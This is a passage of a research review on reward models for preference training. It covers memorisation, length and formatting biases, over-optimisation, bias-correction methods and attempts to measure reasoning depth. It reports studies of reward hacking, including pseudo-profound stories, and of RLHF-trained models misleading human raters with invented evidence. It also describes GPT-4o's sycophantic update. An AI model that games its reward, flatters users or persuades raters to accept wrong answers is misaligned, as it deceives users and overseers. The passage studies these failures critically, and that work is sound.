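A reward model can also lower its loss by memorising particular pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same small language model as a reward model 25 times, on overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they took the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the rater's choice, and subtracted the average for the five models trained without it. If the two averages are 90% and 40%, the models trained on the pair have largely memorised it, because models trained only on the other data lean towards the answer the rater rejected.

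The researchers used two collections of human preferences: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs and answers from 21 language models, and COMMUNITY, with 137,000 pairs. They labelled every answer with 84 features, including length, complexity, politeness, emotion, flattery and refusal. They then tested how well these features and information about the raters and language models together predicted the reward models' performance.

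On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer, more complex or more compliant answer. They got the exceptions right mainly by memorising them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were typically ones where the rater preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. A pair in which a short, deep answer beat a long, shallow one would be the same kind of exception. The model could memorise that the short answer won without learning what made it better, and would then choose wrongly in the next such pair.

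In PRISM, the reward models also learned to associate the style of certain language models with approval. If a usually unpopular language model had written the preferred answer, they often ranked the pair wrongly unless they had trained on it. In COMMUNITY, they memorised choices by a group of less educated raters, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Such associations can raise accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset but are of little use elsewhere.

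The models also memorised pairs more when the rater strongly preferred one answer than when the preference was close. The researchers argue that an ideal reward model would do the reverse, learning general rules for obvious cases and memorising difficult ones. For PRISM, this may be partly because training used the size of each rater's preference, but the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the models were not given that size directly. Many pairs that differ in depth would be close ones, since hurried raters barely notice the difference.

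None of the 84 features measured depth. On unseen pairs, the features and background information explained 52% of the variation in the models' performance in PRISM and 38% in COMMUNITY. Depth could explain some of the rest, but so could noise, especially because the estimate for each unseen pair comes from only five training runs. The results are correlational. The main experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

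The design of a reward model also affects what it learns from the same data. An implicit reward model bases its reward for an answer on how much more likely the language model has become to write that answer since training began. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared this design with ordinary scalar reward models, which have a separate output for the score, using the same starting models, data and loss. In one test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both designs learned the training answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the scalar models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

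Their explanation is that an implicit model raises a response's reward by making its particular words more probable, which can make other words with the same meaning less probable. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics. But an argument keeps its depth when someone rewords it, so a scorer that fails on paraphrases cannot be measuring depth.

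### When errors and length are controlled

If reward models rely so much on surface features, they should do poorly when those features don't help. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on writing, where quality is partly a matter of taste, with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Its prompts cover 51 categories, from poetry and fiction to essays and product reviews, and twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignored instructions.

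After eight hours of training, eleven annotators with experience judging creative work scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were similar in length. This left 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, a large difference on this scale.

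| Type of scorer | Number tested | Average accuracy | Range over models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Their headline figure for generative reward models, 81.8%, comes from one 7-billion-parameter model tested in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50 and 63%. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, as high as the better of those two. LLM judges with stronger reasoning did no better than the others.

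One of the four scalar models, AceMath-7B, was built to score mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-27B, a much larger model from another developer, possibly because of a copying error. Seven of the eight genre scores and the 46.8% average match to the decimal. Leaving out both models raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the overall result hardly depends on them. But the average obscures the success of RM-Mistral-7B. It scored above 53%, which chance alone would rarely produce on 1,200 pairs.

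Ying and colleagues also stress that scores vary widely between genres, in one case from 21.7% to 81.8%. Some of this variation probably comes from small samples. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs.

The benchmark did not entirely remove differences in length either. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, but a few very long texts account for much of that gap, and the medians were 962 and 792. In Chinese the averages were 1,874 and 1,458. A bias towards length would therefore probably have helped the scorers, which makes their low average scores more striking and the one high score harder to interpret. Testing a simple word counter on the same pairs would show how much of that high score could be due to length.

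The benchmark's non-fiction categories come closest to testing for depth, since their guidelines asked annotators whether a text offered "deeper analysis of causes, meanings, or connections". The four scalar models averaged about 59% on these categories over both languages, slightly better than on the whole benchmark. But non-fiction supplied only four of the 51 categories, and the annotators judged accuracy and sincerity as well as depth.

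### Training on readers' votes

The scalar models in that benchmark had learned from other kinds of preference data, so their low scores might reflect the data more than the models' design. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models specifically on fiction, using data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as preferred.

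Several filters made the labels more reliable. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the totals in a pair had to differ by at least a quarter. The preferred story also had to be the later one, so that it could not have won by collecting votes for longer. After these filters, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, so a model could no longer lower its loss by counting words. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

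The best scalar model predicted readers' preferences in 78% of test pairs, and the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 73%. Careful selection of the data mattered more than quantity because, as in the worked example, adding more pairs couldn't make up for a misleading pattern in them. A small model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length balancing levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. When trained on 395,000 pairs also chosen without regard to when the stories had appeared, it levelled off at 65%.

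Generative reward models trained to name the better story directly also reached 78%, but those trained to write a rationale first reached 72%. The training rationales came from GPT-4.1, which alone predicted only 70% of the readers' preferences, so its reasons may have been a poor guide to what they liked.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on stories helps. In its test, a scorer must pick the best of four stories, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Eight existing scalar reward models scored between 15 and 50%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. A reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75%, but another trained on the same pairs from a different starting model reached only 61.4%.

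Some of that improvement may come from another shortcut. In about 30,000 of the training pairs, the preferred story was by a person and the rejected one was a language model's deliberately weakened rewrite of it. A reward model could learn to recognise human authorship from such pairs, much as the models trained on PRISM learned to recognise particular language models. That would help on any test pair where the human story is better, even if the model had not learned what made it better.

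Upvotes are a limited measure of quality because they count how many readers of one forum liked a story enough to click, and no reader has to compare the two stories in a pair. Fein and colleagues note that social motives also influence voting, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, clever wordplay or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. A reward model trained on these votes has learned something about storytelling beyond length and grammar, but the votes can also go to stories that have a good punchline and no depth.

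The preferences also carried over only partly to other readers and stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 of the prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Online workers chose its pick for best 57% of the time and its pick for worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task, so the reward model had learned something that transfers. But these pairs came from opposite ends of its ranking, where its predictions should have been most reliable.

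## What happens when a language model is trained against the reward, and does correcting known biases help?

A reward model with a modest bias makes modest errors when it only compares two existing answers. The same bias matters more when a language model is trained against the reward, because training searches for the answers with the highest reward, which tend to be the ones that benefit most from the bias.

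Suppose an answer's reward is its quality plus an independent bias, such as a bonus or penalty for style. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for bias. This reward model picks the better of two random answers about 65% of the time. If it picks the highest-reward answer of 100, the winner's reward averages 5.6, because rewards have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24 and the highest of 100 values lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in reward, so on average it contributes a fifth of the winner's reward, or 1.1, and bias contributes the other 4.5. Choosing by quality alone would give a winner with an average quality of 2.5.

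| Answers to choose from | Reward of the winner | Its quality | Its bias | Its worth if extreme style does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | −0.1 |

In this example, selection mostly favors the biased style, but quality keeps rising because that style does not make answers worse. The last column instead assumes that an extreme style lowers an answer's quality by 0.05 times the square of the bias, and gives the resulting quality relative to a random answer. The best of 10 now has higher quality than the best of 100, and the best of 1,000 is slightly worse than a random answer, although it has the highest reward.

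### Over-optimisation

Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised answers against the small models, and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores continued to rise. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed a simple curve:

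`gold score = d × (a − b × d)`

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = a / (2b). Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. But the small models were trained to imitate the gold reward model, so the experiment could not reveal any biases the gold model had learned from people.

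Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) later proved that whether quality keeps rising depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If they are as rare as in a normal distribution, optimisation can keep improving quality. If they are much more common, a language model can earn an unlimited reward while its answers are no better than before training, even with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

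A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also only roughly predicts the result of training a language model against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label error, then optimised a language model against each. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 when they picked the best of many answers and 0.61 when they used reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

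### More convincing wrong answers

Training on human feedback might also make errors harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), on questions about long stories and on programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were no better at either task, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers had risen by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers about the stories with selective or invented evidence and subtle causal fallacies.

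A later replication casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the story task and found that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. In their first reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

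Chandna and colleagues then used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They repeated only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the human study, so the original result for programs may still hold. The original team argued that the missing information was realistic because human raters often can't read everything an answer relies on.

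That defence is more persuasive for depth than for questions about a story. Developers can fix the story task by supplying the story. But a hurried rater comparing two explanations may lack the understanding to tell which is deeper, and no missing document would provide it.

### Two releases in April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, has already caused such problems in real products. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which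 had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. OpenAI changed several things in the same update, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Earlier that month, Meta had announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version that developers could download was a different model, which later entered the ranking at about 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. Arena also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which many answers were long, cheerful and full of emoji. This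 was the version that dropped when Arena began correcting for tone and emoji. The gap of about 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes, although the two versions may have differed in more than style.

### Correcting one feature at a time

The simplest correction for length is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word). This penalises a useful step in an argument as much as padding. ODIN, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), instead gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. Training makes one head capture the part of people's preferences that length can predict and keeps the other uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard the first head and train the language model on the second.

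If good answers tend to be longer, correcting for length can remove information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite tests by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two corrections, a two-head model and training data balanced for length. Both weakened the link between reward and length but also made the reward models worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

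Developers can also add counterfactual training data. They rewrite answers to change one feature, then label the version with more of that feature as rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the biases they had measured in the Skywork reward models. Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of controlled pairs, so most of it remained. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

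A third approach edits the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same words, but only one had formatting such as bold text and lists. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that were consistently more active for the formatted answer. Most were in the model's early layers. They then set the ten strongest features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

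They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where the scorer must prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. These are the averages over the six models:

| Formatting of the pair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer has more | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both have the same | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect answer has more | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A scorer that ignored formatting would do equally well in all three rows. The edit reduced the gap between the first and last rows from 42 points to 30, removing just under a third of the effect. The middle row best tests whether the reward models judged content, and the score there fell by one point. Suppressing the preference for formatting made the models less easily misled by it, but no better at telling good answers from bad ones when the formatting was similar.

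### Where the pressure goes

The example at the start of this section can show what happens when a correction removes only part of the bias. Suppose the bias comes equally from two independent features, length and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1.41. In the best of 100 answers, each contributes 2.2 to the reward on average. If a developer removes length from the reward, confidence's contribution rises to 2.9 because it now accounts for a larger share of the differences in reward between answers. Quality also improves, from 1.1 to 1.4, so the correction is worth making, but the winning answers are more overconfident than before.

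With real answers, the outcome can be worse because surface features are related to each other and to quality. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias shifts another and the answers get no better. In their main experiment, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the Skywork reward models. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and trained four models at each setting.

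| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But at the highest setting, the models answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in their answers. Their confidence also became a worse predictor of whether they were right. These problems did not appear without the penalty, so ordinary training against the reward model did not cause them. There was no clear trend in flattery, measured by how often the models changed an answer when the user questioned it.

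Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to hedging. Expressions of doubt take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and other studies have found that reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that hedge. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether the reward model had favoured the more confident answers. Accuracy also changed more than confidence, falling by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The estimate of 41% has a wide confidence interval, from 29 to 52%, and the experiment covered one small language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It shows that correcting length can harm something that nobody was trying to change, but gives weaker evidence that optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence specifically.

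The paper also proves that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such harm. In the proof, the reward is the sum of two surface features and real quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the correction removes one of the surface features. Training with a divergence penalty of strength β then changes the average quality of the language model's answers by

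`change in quality = −(correlation between the removed feature and quality) / β`

The correlation is taken across the language model's own answers before training. Suppose the removed feature is length. If length and quality have a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be worse, quality rises by 0.5/β. If the correlation is +0.5, quality falls by the same amount. The reward model and its test scores are identical in both cases, so developers cannot use them to predict whether quality will rise or fall, even if they know the true quality of every test answer. The same formula gives the change in the other surface feature. To find out what a correction does, developers have to optimise a language model against the corrected reward and examine its answers.

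The researchers define substitution broadly, counting any change in another surface feature, even a decrease. In the case they construct for their proof, the second feature becomes less common. This doesn't affect the proof, but it means that what they call substitution isn't always one bias replacing another.

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length with five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The first, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. When answers to all prompts were pooled, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation, ignoring its sign, grew slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. Some reward models went from preferring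 longer answers to preferring shorter ones. After adjustment for length, the corrected choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones.

The second correction, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's final internal representation. Its choices won 51.5 to 54.4% of contests for four reward models and 46.2% for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein were comparing their own method with a competitor's, but they also reported where theirs failed. A correction can evidently help, though by a few percentage points at most here, and it may harm some reward models.

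Few developers would notice the difference from the tests they usually run. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that in five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers after optimisation but did not track a full set of other surface features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimisation. None of the 30 checked whether the language model had become more confident.

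### Adding penalties as new tricks appear

If nobody can list the tricks in advance, developers can watch for them during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Dynalize that does this. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and looks for bad habits in those that scored above average. It can then write a new penalty that describes the habit precisely enough for a smaller model to check for it in a single answer. Each penalty an answer triggers lowers its reward by half a point. A penalty stays in force until the sampled answers stop triggering it.

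The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks, story writing and counselling. For stories, they used the LitBench reward model, which was trained on Reddit votes. Without penalties, the reward kept rising, but story quality, as graded by another language model, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the reward was lower, but quality peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

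The first penalty for stories appeared at step 10 and was for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or go round in circles, creating "the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". Later penalties covered characters who deliver philosophical lectures and societies invented as a metaphor for one emotional lesson. In counselling, one penalty was for dashes that break up sentences and mimic depth without adding substance. The evidence that the reward models favoured these habits is indirect, because the answers containing them earned above-average rewards but may have scored well for other reasons. Still, one would expect this kind of superficial plausibility from a language model trained to please readers who value profundity.

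Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the reward model itself could learn from the habits they had found. For counselling, they added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected reply triggered at least one. The new reward model predicted preferences about as accurately as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a language model against it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

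They describe the new habits as mostly different from the old ones. One was ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night.", whereas many of the original penalties had been for saying too much. But several old habits returned in similar form, including asking multiple questions at once and repeating the patient's words before asking anything. Retraining did not fully remove the known biases or prevent new ones.

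Dynalize did better than either reward model alone, but its success depends on the models that write and apply the penalties. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the results. Two other language models agreed with its grades for counselling, but it was the only judge of the stories, and no human readers checked them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training the language model to match the judge's preferences.

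### What is left after a correction

Removing a known bias can expose a preference for substance only if the reward model has already learned one. The hypothetical raters described earlier valued both depth and length. If a reward model had learned only those two preferences, it would always choose the deeper of two answers once the preference for length was removed. Real reward models respond to many more features. Lamparth and colleagues report that an independent audit of the reward model in their length experiment tested 17 features. The audit found 10 that the reward model rewarded but a stronger language model disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. After one of these biases is removed, training can still exploit the others.

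Corrections can still delay the point at which more training makes answers worse, and some modestly improve the answers. But none of the methods tested here taught a reward model to detect depth. Dynalize could penalise pseudo-profound dialogue only because a second language model had identified it as empty.

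## Can depth of reasoning be measured?

A measure of depth would let developers label preference data or check whether a reward model had learned to favour deep answers. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for the reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write before they answer. To test a measure, researchers need problems with known answers, so they usually use mathematics, logic or riddles and compare the measure with the share of correct answers. Accuracy is only a partial guide to depth, because a shallow method can also reach the right answer, and open questions have no answer key.

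### Counting tokens and second thoughts

The simplest measure is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this measure with eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and question set, the researchers divided the answers into five groups by length and calculated the correlation between length and accuracy across the groups.

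The correlation between trace length and accuracy averaged −0.59, so longer traces were usually less accurate. It also varied widely. On one competition, the same model had a correlation of +0.87 at its lowest reasoning setting and −0.97 at its highest. A model may write more because a problem needs more steps or because it is stuck, and token count alone doesn't show which.

Words such as "wait" and "actually" are also unreliable signs of reflection. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites earlier work in which methods for detecting insight misclassified superficial hesitation as insight in up to 30% of cases. Token counts are still useful for measuring how much computation an answer took, but using them to reward quality would bring back the length bias that developers are trying to remove.

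### Counting layers of inference

*ReEfBench*, a benchmark by Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), measures how far a trace gets in a logical argument. If Rex is a dog, all dogs are vertebrates and all vertebrates are animals, then "Rex is a vertebrate" has a logical depth of 1 and "Rex is an animal" has a depth of 2. The benchmark uses invented categories instead of real ones like dogs, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion, adding premises until the argument has the required depth, then mixes in irrelevant premises.

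The tested model has to determine whether the conclusion is true, and it can reason in any format. A second language model then extracts the statements from its response, and fixed rules check each statement and calculate its depth. Three annotators labelled 1,000 samples to test the extraction. The extracting model scored an F1 of 94.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels. The premises determine the depth, so it needed no human check.

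These are some of the results on the hardest problems, which had a depth of 11:

| Model | Average depth reached | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking mode | 10.3 | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, non-thinking mode | 7.8 | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 6,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.9 | 700 |

The two best models reached almost the same depth, but one used nearly five times as many tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on a larger model's traces, wrote more than Claude but reached less than half its depth. Fu and colleagues call such models "hollow mimics" because they have learned to write at length without making the logical progress to match. Similarly, the benchmark counts a sentence of reflection as effective only if a new or deeper statement soon follows.

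ReEfBench can therefore distinguish progress from padding, which makes it useful for comparing training methods. But it works only when all the premises and rules are fixed in advance, which is impossible for a question such as why a country's prices rose.

Logical depth is also different from the explanatory depth that Hitchcock and Woodward describe. A tedious proof of a trivial fact can have eleven layers, while the better answer to the mirror question needs only two or three steps.

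### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues looked for a better measure inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the prediction for the next token. Researchers can apply the same output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the late layers:

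`settling layer = first layer at which D(prediction there, final prediction) ≤ g`

`deep-thinking ratio = (tokens with settling layer ≥ ρ × L) / (all tokens)`

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. L is the number of layers. The researchers set the threshold g to 0.5 and the depth fraction ρ to 0.85, so in a model with 36 layers a token counts if its prediction settles at layer 31 or later. In their example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign and the final answer settled late.

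Across the same models and questions, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations. The best measure of the model's confidence averaged 0.61. Preferring shorter answers gave 0.59, so the ratio did only modestly better than a crude rule.

Each correlation also comes from only five group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so a correlation of 0.69 is weak evidence of how often the ratio would identify the better of two answers.

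The selection test is more informative. For each question, the researchers took 48 answers, kept the half with the highest ratios and chose the most common final answer among them. On the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.7%, a gain of less than one question. The main benefit was that it roughly halved the number of tokens generated, because the researchers calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each answer and then stopped generating the half with the lowest ratios.

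Those 50 tokens worked as well as the whole trace, which gave 94.0%. This is convenient, but it makes the ratio hard to interpret as a measure of depth. Fifty tokens are only a few sentences, and most of the reasoning comes after them. The ratio may reflect how the model has interpreted the problem, or how difficult the opening is for it, but it can't depend on the quality of that later reasoning.

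Chen and colleagues present the ratio as a measure of effort and add that tokens that settle early are not worse. The ratio is useful for choosing among many attempts at a problem with a short final answer. Nobody can take a majority vote among essays, and the ratio's correlations with accuracy don't show whether late-settling tokens make an essay deeper.

### Changes of course

Developers of reasoning models have pointed to "Aha!" moments, in which a model interrupts its reasoning with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and takes a new approach. These moments might be a sign of insight if they resembled the restructuring that Köhler saw in his chimpanzee. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro examined more than a million reasoning traces from small Qwen and Llama models at many stages of training. They used GPT-4o to label changes of strategy, and its labels agreed well with human annotators'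 labels on the mathematics problems.

Such shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces. For the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the results differed greatly by task:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics problems | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

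The paper's pooled accuracy is 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, but these figures exaggerate the difference because more than four-fifths of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On the crosswords, the apparent benefit of a shift was not statistically significant when the researchers compared traces for the same clue, and in another of their analyses accuracy was six points lower with a shift.

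The mathematics result is firmer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, those with a shift were still about 8 points less accurate, so the gap isn't only due to hard problems causing both shifts and errors. This doesn't prove that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when its first approach is failing, and might have done even worse by continuing.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined a stricter kind of "Aha!" moment. The model had to have failed on the problem at every earlier stage of training, with few shifts, and its traces with a shift now had to be more accurate than its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions.

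Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do so. When the researchers told the models to think again and make a second attempt, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, regardless of the instruction. Accuracy on the other tasks barely improved.

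The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers leave unresolved whether the pattern holds for open-ended reasoning. Still, the mathematics results give developers no reason to reward a trace for containing a stated change of mind.

### Insight puzzles

Another approach is to choose problems that people solve by insight and count how many a model gets right. Nazonazo are Japanese children's riddles that depend on puns, numbers read as words, or written characters taken apart. In a well-known one, the solver must name a kind of *pan*, the Japanese word for bread, that nobody can eat. The answer is a frying pan. Solvers have to drop the obvious reading, much as Ohlsson's theory of insight describes.

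Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (*The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, 2025) collected 201 of these riddles and gave 120 to people and language models. The 126 human participants averaged 52.9%. Models without a reasoning stage averaged 7.6% and reasoning models 17.6%, but GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the low averages are for an earlier generation of models.

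The human average should also be interpreted with care, because each person answered 20 riddles and the scores clustered at 0 and 20. The researchers connect this to insight being all-or-nothing. Some participants may also have given up, and others may have looked up the answers, since the riddles came from a public website.

More interestingly, models sometimes found an accepted answer and then rejected it. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the traces behind four reasoning models' wrong answers for an accepted solution. They found one in 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors, 25% of Claude Opus 4's, 31% of DeepSeek-R1's and 39% of Grok 4's. They regard these figures as minimums, because the search misses solutions that are worded differently. The figures could also be too high, since a short word can appear in a trace without the model proposing it as the answer.

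In these cases the models seem to have produced the answer but failed to recognise it, which is the reverse of what preference training relies on. So a model that can write a deep explanation may still be a poor judge of depth.

Riddles also test knowledge. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) contains 6,191 original riddles in 51 languages. Models did worse on riddles from some communities than on riddles from communities with widely used languages, and translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap. Much of the remaining difficulty may come from the local knowledge the riddles require. New riddles are a reasonable way to compare how well models get past a misleading first reading, but each riddle has one intended answer, so the score can't rank two correct explanations.

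### Asking a judge to score insight

Research agents search the web and write long reports, which must be scored without an answer key. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to score these reports for insightfulness, meaning analytical nuance and depth of reasoning, and separately for clarity.

*An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) adopted these scores and printed their prompts. The judge scores insightfulness from 0 to 10 and is instructed to look for "original synthesis", less obvious connections and a new way of framing the topic. These criteria are much closer to depth than a token count is. But the prompt also caps answers with vague suggestions at 8 and calls practical applicability "paramount", although a deep explanation need not recommend anything.

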